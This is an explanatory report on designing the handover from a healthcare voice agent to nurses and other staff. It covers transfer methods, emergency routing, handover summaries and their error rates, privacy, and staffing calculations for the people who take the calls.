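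The nurse may be busy or away from her desk, so the agent needs a limit on how long it rings her. In one example by Sparks and colleagues, the phone rings until the caller gets tired of waiting. In a W3C example, the system waits 60 seconds and then tells the caller to try again later. Neither is acceptable for a breathless patient. A service could ring several nurses at once for 20 seconds and then an on-call clinician for another 20. If nobody answers, the agent should tell the patient to call the emergency services if the symptoms could be dangerous, and arrange a callback if the patient can safely wait.

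Even with several nurses on call, some patients may not reach one. If three nurses each have a 70% chance of answering, independently of one another, 2.7% of calls will go unanswered. On the line that hands over 392 calls a day, that is about 11 patients a day. The true number could be much higher, because nurses tend to be busy at the same time.

The agent may also stop waiting for the nurse just as she answers. Sparks and colleagues warn that if the system then cancels the call and switches to a blind transfer, the patient may get a busy signal because the nurse has already picked up the phone. They recommend continuing with the attended transfer and playing a sound to the nurse, who might otherwise hear silence and hang up.

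The agent tells the nurse the patient's name and main problem and shows the rest of the summary on her screen. If the screen fails, she still has the most important facts, and if it shows someone else's record, she can notice that the name doesn't match. The spoken part adds perhaps 20 seconds, or about 5%, to a seven-minute call.

The nurse accepts the call by pressing a key. A spoken "yes" is less reliable because the agent could mistake a voicemail greeting for consent. The nurse can decline if she is dealing with another emergency. If she declines or presses nothing within ten seconds, the agent tries the next person.

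The agent connects the nurse and the patient, introduces them and checks that each can hear the other. If the patient has hung up, the nurse already has his number and can phone him. An attended transfer can also fail here if the new call goes to the wrong device. Sparks and colleagues suggest trying again and, if that fails too, either using a blind transfer or giving up. Keeping both people connected through the agent's own system, as a bridge transfer does, is safer for a sick patient.

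The agent leaves the call once the nurse and the patient are talking. It may interrupt them if it stays too long, but if it leaves too early, nobody may notice that one of them can't hear the other. The system should keep the escalation open until the nurse records that she has spoken to the patient, so that a call that drops after ten seconds doesn't count as a completed handover.

### What trials of warm handoffs found

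The closest randomized comparison of a warm transfer with a written referral is *Warm Handoff Versus Fax Referral for Linking Hospitalized Smokers to Quitlines* (Richter, Faseru and colleagues, 2016), a study of inpatients in Kansas hospitals who planned to stay off cigarettes after discharge. In the warm handoff group, a staff member called a quitline, a telephone service that helps people stop smoking, and handed the patient the phone. In the other group, staff faxed a referral to the quitline when the patient was discharged.

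In the warm handoff group, 99.6% of patients enrolled with the quitline, compared with 59.6% of the fax group. Six months later, tests confirmed that 25.4% of the warm handoff group and 25.3% of the fax group had stopped smoking, so the warm handoff had no detectable effect on quitting.

The extra enrollments may still have helped some people quit. The 95% confidence interval runs from a quit rate 18% lower than the fax group's to one 24% higher, or roughly 5 percentage points lower to 6 higher. If enrolling raised a smoker's chance of quitting by 5 points, enrolling another 40% of patients would raise the overall rate by only 2 points, which the trial could easily have missed.

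The groups also differed in counseling and medication use. *Fidelity monitoring across the seven studies in the Consortium of Hospitals Advancing*, which gives the size of the trial as 1,054 patients, reports that the warm handoff group received a shorter counseling session at the bedside. Patients in the fax group were more likely to report using medication to stop smoking after discharge (32% compared with 25%). The fax group's additional counseling and medication may have made up for its lower enrollment. The warm handoff did cost the hospitals less ($5.77 compared with $9.41 for fax).

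Fax referral probably works less well at many hospitals than it did in this trial. The trial's published plan, *Using “warm handoffs” to link hospitalized smokers with tobacco treatment after discharge*, notes that quitlines usually reach and enroll fewer than half of the smokers referred by fax.

Another trial supports callbacks, though it did not test live transfers. Vidrine, Shete and colleagues (2013), in *Ask-Advise-Connect*, randomly assigned ten family clinics in Houston to two ways of referring smokers to a quitline. Five clinics gave smokers a card and encouraged them to call. The other five sent the quitline the details of smokers who agreed, and the quitline phoned them within 48 hours. In the callback clinics, 7.8% of all identified smokers enrolled (about 160 of 2,052), compared with 0.6% in the card clinics (about 10 of 1,611).

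An agent that reads out a phone number and ends the call does much the same as the clinics that handed out cards. Smokers may be especially likely to put off a call about quitting, so the gap could be smaller for someone worried about a new symptom. But patients in the 2017 chemotherapy trial also rarely phoned their oncology team, so the problem isn't limited to smoking.

Piñeiro, Vidrine and colleagues later used the callback method in 13 clinics for low-income patients (*Implementation of Ask-Advise-Connect in a Safety Net Healthcare System*, 2018). Of 40,888 smokers, 11.8% enrolled. After six months, 16.6% said they had stopped smoking, but biochemical tests confirmed only 4.5%. The study had no comparison group, so neither figure can show whether the referrals helped. The gap between the two figures suggests that patients' own reports are not enough to judge a handover.

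Results from mental health care are less consistent. There, a warm handoff usually means that a family doctor introduces the patient to a therapist in the same clinic. *Brief introductions to increase engagement with integrated psychology services in primary care* followed 171 referred patients. A later visit was completed by 80.3% of those who had a brief introduction and 57.1% of the others. In *Nice to meet you*, a project to increase the number of warm handoffs, 73.1% of patients came back after a warm handoff, compared with 49.5% without one. The difference remained even when the later appointment was with a different therapist.

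Neither study assigned patients at random. Patients who have time to stay and meet a therapist may also be more willing to return, so the introduction may explain only part of the difference. *Warm Handoffs and Attendance at Initial Integrated Behavioral Health Appointments* (Pace, Gergen-Barnett and colleagues, 2018) looked back at 2,690 referrals at a hospital that serves many low-income patients. After adjusting for diagnosis, insurance and other differences, it found that warm handoffs didn't raise the odds of attending. Patients were more likely to attend if their appointment was within 30 days of the referral. This study wasn't randomized either, but it suggests that a warm handoff can't make up for a long wait.

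One randomized study, *Examining the Utility of a Telehealth Warm Handoff in Integrated Primary Care*, did find a benefit among 560 participants, but it measured what they said they would do after watching a video. The odds of saying they would continue treatment were 1.92 times as high with a warm handoff as with an ordinary referral in a standard clinic. Compared with that same referral, the odds were 1.35 times as high with an ordinary referral in a clinic with its own mental health staff, so the setting seems to account for part of the benefit.

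Referrals for social needs such as childcare and education show similar results. *Screening and Referral Care Delivery Services and Unmet Health-Related Social Needs*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 41% of children connected with an education service after a direct referral, compared with 18% after an indirect one. Only 25% and 11%, respectively, went on to take part, so counting connections would overstate the help families received.

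There is therefore fairly good evidence that direct handoffs help people make contact, but only weak evidence that they improve health. Contact matters more on an urgent call than it does for smokers, who can still quit with a nicotine patch if the quitline fails to reach them. A patient with a failing heart can't treat himself while he waits in a queue. That is a good reason to prefer warm transfers for urgent calls, though it rests on reasoning rather than a trial.

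A search found no trial that compared warm and cold transfers from an AI agent. In the studies of warm handoffs, a doctor, nurse or counselor whom the patient had met made the introduction, and patients may trust an introduction by software less. Vendors' claims of "seamless" transfers don't establish which method is better, because counting completed transfers can't show whether patients would have done worse with another method.

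### Making a callback reliable

A callback suits patients who can safely wait, and it spares them from holding. The agent should give a time, such as "before four this afternoon", and assign the call to a particular person or team to make sure it happens. It should also check the best number and say what will appear on the patient's screen, since many people ignore calls from unknown numbers.

If the patient doesn't answer, the nurse should try again and then call another contact the patient has approved. An unanswered call about a late refill can wait until the next day, but if the patient reported new dizziness, a nurse needs to decide the same day whether to send someone to check on them.

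Before ending the call, the agent should tell the patient which changes would make it unsafe to keep waiting for the callback, and give them a number that somebody will answer in the meantime. A callback should never be the only response to a red flag, even if the nurse expects to phone within ten minutes.

### Why an agent shouldn't simply dial 911

Having the agent call the emergency services itself may not be the safest option. The SIP transfer guidance by Sparks and colleagues has no procedure for emergency calls, so the service running the agent has to work one out from how these calls are routed.

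In the United States, a 911 call goes to one of thousands of local centers. When a patient dials from a cell phone, the network chooses the center based on the phone's estimated position or the nearby cell tower. For a landline, it uses the line's address. An internet phone service usually uses an address the customer registered.

When an agent that runs in the cloud dials 911, the call may reach the wrong dispatcher, because the agent's phone line may be registered to the hospital or to the vendor's head office in another state. If a patient in Tucson reports chest pain and the agent dials 911 on a line registered in San Francisco, a San Francisco dispatcher may answer. The dispatcher would see the wrong address and phone number, and would have to locate the patient and then reach the 911 center in Tucson. Some internet phone lines can't call 911 at all.

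When an agent transfers or bridges a patient to 911, a gateway or the agent's phone system places a new call that doesn't carry the location of the patient's phone. The area code doesn't show where the patient is either, because people keep their cell phone numbers when they move.

Most patients will therefore get help fastest by hanging up and dialing 911 themselves. The agent should say so in one short sentence, ask "Can you do that now?" and end the call when the patient says yes. It should not first ask for a date of birth or finish its list of questions. If the agent placed the call, it has to hang up too, because some landlines stay connected until the caller disconnects.

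A nurse should phone the patient a few minutes later to check that help is coming. The patient may still be talking to the dispatcher, so an unanswered call doesn't prove that something is wrong. If a second call also goes unanswered, the nurse should contact the emergency center that covers the patient's location.

Some patients should not be left to call emergency services alone. They may be confused, about to faint or unable to use the phone. Someone with suicidal thoughts may agree to call for help and then not do it. A human should stay on the line with these patients while a colleague contacts emergency services. If someone else is in the room with the patient, that person can dial 911 from a second phone while the patient keeps talking.

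The colleague faces the same routing problem as the agent. A nurse in Denver who dials 911 will normally reach a center for Denver, even if the patient is in Tucson. So the service needs a current list of the direct numbers that emergency centers use for calls from outside their area. Staff also need to know where the patient is now, since the address in the medical record may be wrong or the patient may be away from home. The agent should ask for the location as soon as it's clear that the patient can't dial.

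### Choosing the route

The choice depends on how soon the patient needs help, whether staff can answer now, and whether the patient can dial, wait or answer a later call. The table applies these questions to three calls in the United States. Its time limits are suggestions for a clinical lead to adjust.

| Call | Staff can answer now | No staff can answer now | The patient can't act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
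| Chest pain happening now | The patient hangs up and dials 911, and a nurse phones to check within five minutes | The patient hangs up and dials 911, and the system alerts an on-call clinician to phone and check | Warm transfer to a nurse, who stays on the line while a colleague calls the patient's local emergency center |
| Question about a missed dose of medication | Warm transfer to a nurse or pharmacist | Callback the same day, by a stated time and before the next dose is due | Warm transfer to a nurse, who stays on the line until the patient or a caregiver understands what to do |
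| Complaint about a bill | Queue transfer with a summary | Callback the next working day | A clerk phones the patient or a relative whom the patient has authorized |

If a patient has current chest pain and can dial, the agent should tell them to call emergency services first, even when a nurse is available, because talking to the nurse would only delay the ambulance. If the pain happened last week and has gone, a warm transfer to a nurse is more suitable, because she can ask further questions before deciding whether an ambulance is needed. When the agent can't tell whether the pain is current, it should ask once and treat an unclear answer as a yes.

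The most dangerous case is when a patient can't act and nobody at the service answers. A service that takes clinical calls at night therefore needs at least one other person, such as a hospital switchboard operator, who can stay on the line and contact the right emergency center. If that person doesn't answer either, the agent should keep talking to the patient, try to get someone nearby to help and use whatever emergency connection it has, because reaching the wrong dispatcher is better than making no call.

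Medication questions vary more in urgency than the table shows. A patient who missed one tablet this morning can usually wait for a pharmacist to call back before the next dose. A patient who took a double dose of an anticoagulant and is now bleeding heavily needs emergency services. The agent should therefore ask about symptoms before it offers a callback.

A billing complaint can also turn into a clinical call. If the caller says, "I stopped buying the tablets because I couldn't afford them", the agent should transfer them to a nurse or pharmacist first, and the billing office can call back later.

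## What the agent should tell the human

A nurse who accepts a transfer has only a few seconds to learn who is on the line and what is wrong. The agent tells her both in a handover summary, partly aloud and partly on her screen. The studies described here examined how clinicians brief one another and how often language models make mistakes in clinical notes. None tested a voice agent that briefs a nurse during a call, so their results apply only indirectly.

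### The first ten seconds

At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, the agent can say 25 words in ten seconds. For the man with heart failure, it could say: "Robert Hale, 72, identity confirmed. Heart failure, home two days. Breathless lying down since last night. He's at home, alone, and can talk." The nurse can read the rest while she talks to him.

| Information | How to pass it on | What can go wrong without it |
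|---|---|---|
| Identity, and whether the agent verified it | Aloud | The nurse opens the wrong record or discusses it with a relative |
| Reason for the handover | Aloud | She treats a call about a symptom as a refill request |
| Where the patient is now | Aloud if an ambulance may be needed, otherwise on screen | Staff send help to an old address |
| Callback number | On screen | Nobody can reach the patient if the line drops |
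| The patient's own words | One phrase aloud, the rest on screen | The nurse gets only the software's interpretation |
| Values the patient reported | On screen, with the unit and time | "150" could be a weight or a blood pressure |
| Advice the agent has given | On screen, or aloud if the patient may have acted on it | The patient takes a second dose |
| What remains unknown | Aloud if it concerns a red flag, otherwise on screen | The nurse assumes the answer was no |

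A handoff can easily leave out what is still unknown. "No chest pain" on a screen could mean that the patient said he had none or that nobody asked him. Each red flag therefore needs three possible entries: yes, no and not asked.

Some vendors recommend passing on much more. *The human-in-the-loop (HITL) pattern for voice agents* (Hall, 2026), a guide from the voice-software company LiveKit, lists a full transcript, confidence scores, the caller's mood and past interactions. A transcript helps the human check a doubtful answer, but a five-minute call produces about 750 words, which take around three minutes to read. NHS Scotland's *handover communication* guideline warns that an overly long handover could, in theory, cause harm.

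### SBAR and I-PASS

Clinicians have many standard formats for briefing one another. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, looked at handovers within a hospital unit and found that only two formats, SBAR and I-PASS, had more than one study of patient safety.

SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety* (Müller, Jürgens and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a nurse phoning a doctor. Her patient is having trouble breathing (situation) and has chronic lung disease (background). The nurse hears no breath sounds on the right side and suspects a collapsed lung (assessment), so she asks the doctor to come immediately (recommendation).

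A voice agent can report the situation and background, but it can't physically examine the patient. If the template requires an assessment, the language model will write a guess, such as "likely anxiety", where the nurse expects a clinical judgment. The agent should instead use the assessment field to name the rule that triggered the handover. Its recommendation should be the response time that the hospital has set for that rule.

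I-PASS stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the person taking over repeats the main points. This is especially useful when software gives the briefing, because the patient usually can't hear it. LiveKit's system, for example, puts the caller on hold while the agent briefs the human. If the nurse then repeats the main points to the patient, the patient can correct any mistakes.

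*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) compared error rates before and after nine hospitals trained their resident physicians to use I-PASS. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from care fell from 4.7 to 3.3. The spoken handover took 2.5 minutes per patient, about the same as before.

The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the improvement. But injuries that staff could not have prevented barely changed (3.0 and 2.8 per 100 admissions), so it is less likely that the patients were simply healthier in the second period. The residents also received workshops, role-play and feedback from senior doctors who watched their handovers, so the format alone may achieve less. AHRQ found two randomized trials of I-PASS. Patient outcomes did not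 improve significantly in either, though better communication has little effect on some of those outcomes, such as length of stay. AHRQ rated the evidence as moderate for I-PASS and low for SBAR.

Müller and colleagues found 11 studies of SBAR, nine of them weak in quality. Of the 26 patient outcomes measured, eight improved significantly, 11 improved without a statistical test, six did not change significantly and one got worse. The evidence for SBAR was strongest for phone calls. The only randomized trial among the 11 tested SBAR in nursing-home calls about anticoagulants and was one of the five studies that found a significant improvement. In a later German trial in intensive care, doctors received either an extended SBAR checklist or an unrelated one on the same tablet computer. Deaths, length of stay and readmissions to intensive care did not differ significantly between the two groups.

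All this evidence comes from handovers between clinicians, who can examine the patient and notice when a detail makes no clinical sense. A hospital can reasonably use the I-PASS order and have the receiver repeat the information back at the end, but it can't assume that a voice agent using the format will reduce errors by a quarter.

### How a generated summary goes wrong

A summary can be wrong because the agent misheard the patient. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure and hydroxyzine treats itching and anxiety, but the names sound alike on a poor line. Missing a negation is just as dangerous, and the recognizer only has to miss one syllable to turn "I haven't taken it" into "I have taken it". The summarizer can also drop a condition and shorten "no pain unless I climb the stairs" to "no pain".

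Other errors arise even when the transcript is correct. The model may leave something out or state an inference as a fact, for example by writing "patient is anxious" about someone who only talked quickly. Mukherjee and colleagues write that in long calls a model can attach an answer to the wrong question. A "yes" about taking tablets could then appear as a "yes" about bleeding.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) examines errors in consultation notes written by language models. The researchers work for Tortus AI, which sells note-writing software. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* gives their main results. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found that 1.47% contained hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the original conversation. About 44% of the hallucinations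 could have affected the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The omission rate was 3.45%.

These rates are per sentence, so the risk for a whole summary is higher. If errors were independent and occurred at the same rates, a ten-sentence summary would have a 14% chance of containing at least one hallucination and a 6% chance of containing a significant one. On the line that hands over 392 calls a day, about 25 summaries a day would contain an invented statement that could affect care. The true number could be lower, because errors often cluster in the same notes and the study averaged results from 18 different setups, or higher, because a live phone call is harder to transcribe.

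*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found the same two kinds of error in summaries of 100 emergency visits by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. The errors had a low potential for harm on average, but that doesn't rule out a few dangerous ones. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review, warns that omitting safety-critical information may be as harmful as inventing it. Omissions are also harder for the nurse to catch, because nothing on her screen shows that information is missing.

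The simplest protection is to keep the language model away from information that doesn't need rewriting. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that drafts handover notes at three hospitals in Taiwan. The hospitals' own nursing system fills in the section that identifies the patient, and the model never receives those details. In the sections it drafts, the model is instructed to use only the data provided and to add no new values, assumptions or inferences. A voice agent can likewise copy the patient's phone number and prescribed doses from the record, and quote his description of the symptom with a link to the recording.

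### Hippocratic AI's audit of its forms

Hippocratic AI's own figures suggest that a better summarizer would solve less than half of the problem for a hospital that wants better summaries. The company's agent fills in forms during a call, such as a list of answers to health questions. Mukherjee and colleagues report that human experts checked every field in a random 2.5% of calls during two periods in late 2025. The experts corrected at least one field in 0.58% of the checked calls in one period and 0.44% in the other.

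The company traced the errors in 60% of the faulty calls to speech recognition or to orchestration, the software that connects the agent's components. This 60% includes calls for which nobody had set up the form-filling. The form-filling model itself caused the errors in the other 40%, so even a perfect model would have left most of the faulty calls uncorrected.

The low error rates may not apply to a live handover. They describe the final form, which the software produces after the call ends by rereading the whole conversation and resolving any conflicting answers. A nurse who takes over mid-call sees only the first draft. The extra checks matter a great deal, as the company gives a form-filling error rate of 15.0% for its main model alone and 0.5% for the full system.

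The audit also provides little evidence about the calls that most need an accurate summary. Hippocratic AI escalated only 0.77% of its connected calls in August 2025, so a random sample contains few handovers. The audit covers form fields, so it doesn't measure how often free-text summaries present guesses as facts.

One of the company's safeguards would work during a live call. The agent reads names, phone numbers, medicines and dates back to the patient and saves only the details the patient confirms. This takes time, so an agent handing over an urgent call should skip it and mark the details as unconfirmed.

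### How far the nurse should trust the summary

People tend to stay close to the first information they receive, which psychologists call anchoring. A nurse who reads "question about dose" will probably ask about the dose first, and may interpret the patient's tiredness as a side effect of the tablet. A search found no study that measured anchoring in nurses who receive summaries from a voice agent. The risk is still plausible, because a language model writes a wrong statement as fluently as a correct one. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that readers often can't distinguish a language model's output from an expert's.

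Telling nurses to check the summary may not be enough. In Taiwan, nurses had to review and confirm each AI draft. The average time to complete a handover note fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes, depending on the hospital and shift, to 1.2–2.5 minutes. This saved hundreds of hours a month, but these times don't measure how carefully the nurses read the drafts.

The nurse could ignore the summary and ask everything again. She would catch many of its errors and might hear something new. But if the agent's questions took four minutes, repeating them on 392 calls a day would take 26 hours of nursing time. It would also exhaust a breathless patient and annoy others. Hall says the most common complaint about transfers from voice agents is having to explain the problem again, though he gives no data. If the nurse trusted the summary completely, she would avoid these problems but catch none of its errors.

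A reasonable middle rule is for the nurse to confirm the few facts that would change what she does next. If Mr. Hale is breathless while sitting still, he may need an ambulance, so she should ask about that even if the summary already includes an answer. She can skip asking whether he left hospital two or three days ago, because the answer wouldn't change her decision. Three questions of ten seconds each would take a little over three hours a day across all 392 calls.

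The wording of a question also affects how reliable the answer is. A tired patient may agree to "You're taking fifteen milligrams, is that right?" without listening closely, but he has to supply the dose himself if asked "What does it say on the box?"

This rule doesn't catch omissions, because the nurse can't confirm a fact that isn't on her screen. She should begin with an open question such as "What's worrying you most?" and let the patient finish. If his account contradicts the summary on an important point, she should stop relying on it and ask everything again, since the bad line or unfamiliar accent that caused one error has probably caused others.

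### Privacy, recording and consent

The person who takes the call should receive only what their job requires. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA generally limits disclosures to the minimum necessary, but it exempts disclosures to clinicians for treatment. A nurse can see everything relevant to the patient's breathing, while a billing clerk should see the bill but not a transcript that mentions depression. Hall suggests that the agent say, "I'll share everything we've discussed so you won't need to repeat yourself", but a hospital's agent shouldn't promise to share everything, and "I'll tell the nurse about your breathing" is more accurate.

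In its summary, the agent should tell the nurse whether it has verified the caller and name anyone else on the call. If the caller is unverified, the nurse can still listen to the symptoms and give urgent advice, but she should not read out the medical record. A son may be able to describe his father's symptoms without having permission to hear his father's test results. Even a verified patient may be on speakerphone, so the nurse should ask whether he can talk freely before raising anything sensitive.

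The summary needs to include whether the patient agreed to be recorded, refused or wasn't asked, because agreeing to one recording doesn't automatically cover the call after the transfer. The nurse joins as a new party, and the hospital's phone system may start a second recording. Federal law allows a recording if one party consents, but California and some other states require everyone's consent. If the patient refused, both the agent and the phone system must stop recording, and discussing this shouldn't delay an urgent transfer.

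If the call between the patient and the nurse runs through the agent's system, the agent may continue to receive their conversation. The hospital should either switch off the agent's transcription when the nurse takes over or tell both people that it is still running. Hall also recommends using human corrections as training data. Patients who agree to a recording for their care have not necessarily agreed to its use for training, so the hospital needs to address that use separately.

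### One call, two summaries

The agent asks Mr. Hale how he has been since he came home. "Not too bad," he says, "but I slept in the chair again. Can't get my breath lying down." When it asks about his medicines, he replies, "Fifty of the new one. I haven't had the water tablet since I got home. It keeps me up all night." He hasn't weighed himself either. The agent doesn't ask about chest pain.

The recognizer writes "fifteen of the new one" and "I have had the water tablet since I got home". Both are plausible, but the recognizer's confidence in them is low. The table shows two summaries an agent could produce from this transcript.

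| | Poor summary | Good summary |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and location | Robert Hale, 72 | Robert Hale, 72; name and date of birth match the record; at home, alone; callback number checked |
| Reason for handover | Question about dose | Breathless when lying down |
| Symptoms | Tired after hospital stay, sleeping poorly | "I slept in the chair again. Can't get my breath lying down." |
| Water tablet | Taking as prescribed | Possibly taking it; answer unclear, recording attached |
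| New blood-pressure tablet | Taking only 15 mg, misread the label | Prescribed 50 mg; heard "fifteen", not confirmed |
| Chest pain | None | Not asked |
| Weight | Left blank | Not measured since leaving hospital |
| Advice given | Left blank | None |

With the poor summary, the nurse thinks the problem is a dosing mistake. She tells Mr. Hale to take 50 mg, which he already does, and he may conclude that he needs an extra tablet. She books a routine call for the following week. He doesn't mention his breathing because he has already told the agent about it.

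With the good summary, the nurse first asks whether he is short of breath now, while sitting still, and whether he has any chest pain. He says no to both. She then asks which tablets he has taken since he came home, and he says he stopped the water tablet. That tablet removes excess fluid, so a man with heart failure who stops taking it and can't breathe lying down may have fluid building up in his lungs. The nurse arranges for a clinician to see him that day and tells him to call 911 if he becomes breathless sitting up or develops chest pain.

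## Staffing the people who receive the calls

An escalation rule works only if someone is free to take the call and is allowed to help the patient. The best evidence on staffing failures comes from two large public phone lines, NHS 111 in England and the Veterans Crisis Line in the United States. People answer the calls on both lines, so this evidence shows what happens when callers outnumber staff, but not how a voice agent changes the work. The waiting times below for a hypothetical line are calculated, not measured.

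### Who may take which call

| Who answers | Calls they can take | What they must pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist or clerk | Appointments, bills, portal passwords | Any question about whether a symptom can wait |
| Registered nurse | New or worsening symptoms, using protocols a doctor has approved | Changes to a prescription |
| Pharmacist | Missed or doubled doses, side effects, interactions | Symptoms that need an examination |
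| Prescriber (doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant) | Changes of treatment, cases the protocols don't cover | Emergencies that need an ambulance |
| Crisis counselor | Suicidal thoughts, acute distress | An overdose or injury |

According to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026), a call handler, the least specialized person in the service, begins the triage and finds out whether the caller needs a clinician. In the year to March 2026, 45% of triaged calls went on to a clinician or clinical adviser. A hospital that has clerks take the calls its agent hands over from a symptom line should therefore expect many patients to need a second transfer.

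Crisis counselors are often not licensed clinicians. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Veterans Crisis Line Caller Response and Quality Assurance Concerns* (2016) notes that the line required no particular license or degree, though most of its responders had a degree or counseling experience. The line's accreditation required 40 hours of training, which prepares responders to talk with suicidal callers but not to judge whether tablets a caller has already taken are dangerous.

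In the United States, telephone triage counts as nursing, and the nurse generally needs a license that is valid where the patient is during the call. Most states belong to the Nurse Licensure Compact, which lets a nurse with a multistate license practice in every member state. In other states, the nurse needs a separate license. Prescribers face similar limits. The agent should therefore ask where the patient is before it picks a nurse, since a patient who is traveling may be in a state where the hospital's nurses can't advise him. Nobody needs a license to tell a patient with chest pain to dial 911, so a licensing check should never delay that advice.

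### How many people the line needs

On the line with 10,000 calls a day, the agent hands over 392. Suppose they arrive over ten hours and each takes a nurse ten minutes, including reading the summary and writing notes. That makes 3,920 minutes of work in a 600-minute day, enough to keep about 6.5 nurses busy without a break.

Seven nurses look sufficient, but calls don't arrive at even intervals. Five may come in two minutes and none in the next ten, and the nurses can't use the quiet minutes to answer calls that haven't come yet. Erlang C, a formula named after the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang, estimates how long callers wait as a result:

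mean wait = chance that everyone is busy × average call length ÷ (staff − load)

The chance that everyone is busy depends on the load, *A*, which is 6.53 here, and the number of staff, *N*. It equals *T* ÷ (*S* + *T*), where *T* is (*A*^*N* ÷ *N*!) × *N* ÷ (*N* − *A*), and *S* is the sum of *A*^*k* ÷ *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *N* − 1. With eight nurses, the chance is 49%, so the mean wait is 0.49 × 10 ÷ 1.47, or about 3.4 minutes.

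| Nurses answering | Share of their time on calls | Callers who have to wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 93% | 81% | About 17 minutes |
| 8 | 82% | 49% | About 3.4 minutes |
| 9 | 73% | 29% | About 1.2 minutes |
| 10 | 65% | 16% | About 27 seconds |

Adding an eighth nurse cuts the average wait by 14 minutes, while adding a tenth cuts it by less than one. Keeping nurses on the phone 93% of the time means accepting an average wait of 17 minutes. Some callers still face long waits when the average is short. With eight nurses, about a quarter of callers wait more than five minutes, and with ten, about 3% do, or 11 people a day.

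The formula assumes that calls arrive at random at a steady average rate, that their lengths follow a particular random distribution, and that nobody hangs up. But some callers hang up, which shortens the wait for everyone else, so a short average wait can be a sign that patients have given up.

Peaks cause longer waits. If one part of the day is 30% busier than average, about 51 transfers arrive each hour. Ten nurses would then have a mean wait of about 3.5 minutes if the rush lasted long enough for the queue to settle. Eight nurses can finish only 48 calls an hour, so their queue would keep growing until the rush ended.

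The VA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Veterans Crisis Line* (2017) describes a staffing model based on the highest volume for each 15-minute interval, rather than the average. The model also allowed for losing 36% of paid time to vacation, sickness, breaks and training. At that rate, a hospital that wants ten nurses answering calls has to pay for nearly 16.

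But forecasts can be badly wrong. Before the crisis line adopted a shorter number in July 2022, a contractor's model predicted that calls would rise by 122% to 154%. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Veterans Crisis Line Implementation of 988 Press 1 Preparation and Leaders’ Response* (2024) found that calls rose by 12.5% from the same months of the previous year. A hospital with a new agent has even less history to forecast from, so it should measure its transfers in a small pilot before it sets the rota.

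### Setting the threshold and the rota together

When a clinical lead makes the agent more cautious, the hospital needs more nurses to take the transferred calls. If a lower threshold adds 100 transfers a day, the mean wait for all callers with ten nurses rises from 27 seconds to about 2.5 minutes, and the hospital needs two more nurses to bring it back down. The 1,200 extra transfers that seemed worth accepting to catch three more urgent callers would require at least 27 nurses just to keep up.

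Urgent callers also need to go ahead of the others. Suppose the agent marks a quarter of its transfers as urgent, and eight nurses always take those first when they finish a call. Urgent callers then wait about 47 seconds on average and everyone else about 4.2 minutes, compared with 3.4 minutes for all callers in a single queue. The shorter wait for urgent callers is worth the longer wait for the others, and it requires no extra staff.

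Reserving nurses for urgent callers would be a mistake with a team of eight. If two of the eight took only urgent calls, those callers would wait about 20 minutes on average, because both nurses can easily be busy while the other six may be free. Urgent calls need a separate queue, but the same pool of nurses should answer all calls.

Because priority depends on the agent's label, a caller whose danger nobody has recognized now waits longer than before. The service can limit this harm by moving callers up the queue once they have waited more than a few minutes, and by letting the agent change the label if the patient gets worse.

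### Waiting and hanging up on NHS 111

NHS 111 received nearly 20 million calls in the year to March 2026. Callers waited 54 seconds on average, and about 614,000 of them (3%) hung up before anyone answered. NHS England's standards are an average wait of no more than 20 seconds and no more than 3% of calls abandoned, so the service missed the first and roughly met the second.

More callers hang up in months when the wait is longer. In September 2025, callers waited 45 seconds on average and 2.9% hung up, according to NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection (provisional)* (2025). NHS England's provisional figures for December show an average wait of 84 seconds, with 4.8% hanging up.

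December was also busier, with 61,000 calls a day against 51,000, but demand isn't the whole explanation. NHS England (2026) reports that the wait rose from 64 seconds in May 2026 to 81 seconds in June, even though calls fell by 1,700 a day from 56,600. The share of callers who hung up also rose, from 3.4% to 4.6%. Fewer staff or longer calls could explain these increases. July was quieter still, but NHS England's provisional figure for the wait was 80 seconds.

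NHS 111 took an average of 81 seconds to answer calls that month. It answered 75% within 60 seconds, so the other quarter must have waited at least 2.4 minutes on average. A hospital should set its limit on the longest waits rather than the average, because answering most callers at once doesn't make up for leaving a man with chest pain waiting ten minutes.

These figures don't show what happened to the people who hung up. Some may have felt better or gone to a pharmacy, and others may have been too ill to stay on the line. A service has to phone them back to find out. A voice agent makes this easier because the system already has the number and often the reason for the call.

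### The Veterans Crisis Line and its backup centers

The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs the Veterans Crisis Line, a 24-hour suicide prevention service. When its own responders are busy, calls roll over to backup centers run by contractors. When the line opened in 2007, managers expected about 10% of calls to roll over. Between April and November 2016, 28% did, or nearly 109,000 calls.

In 2016 the inspectors confirmed that some of the calls sent to backup centers had reached voicemail instead of a person. Military Times (2016) reported that staff at one center didn't know they had a voicemail system, and nobody returned the calls. No one had set a time limit for backup centers to answer.

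A year later, two of the four backup centers were still placing callers in a queue that could hold them indefinitely, even if another center had someone free. One center lost about 30% of its callers over five months. The VA Office of Inspector General pointed out that a veteran could queue for 30 minutes without the wait being recorded as time on hold, because the line measured hold time only after someone had answered. A hospital can avoid this by measuring the wait from when the voice agent decides to hand over the call until a human speaks to the patient, including the time spent in every queue.

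Rollovers peaked at 35% in October 2016, the month the line opened a second site in Atlanta. Managers had diverted more than 16,000 hours of experienced staff's time from their usual work to training the newcomers and helping run the site. A hospital that launches a voice agent will also need its nurses for testing and training, just when the number of transfers is hardest to predict.

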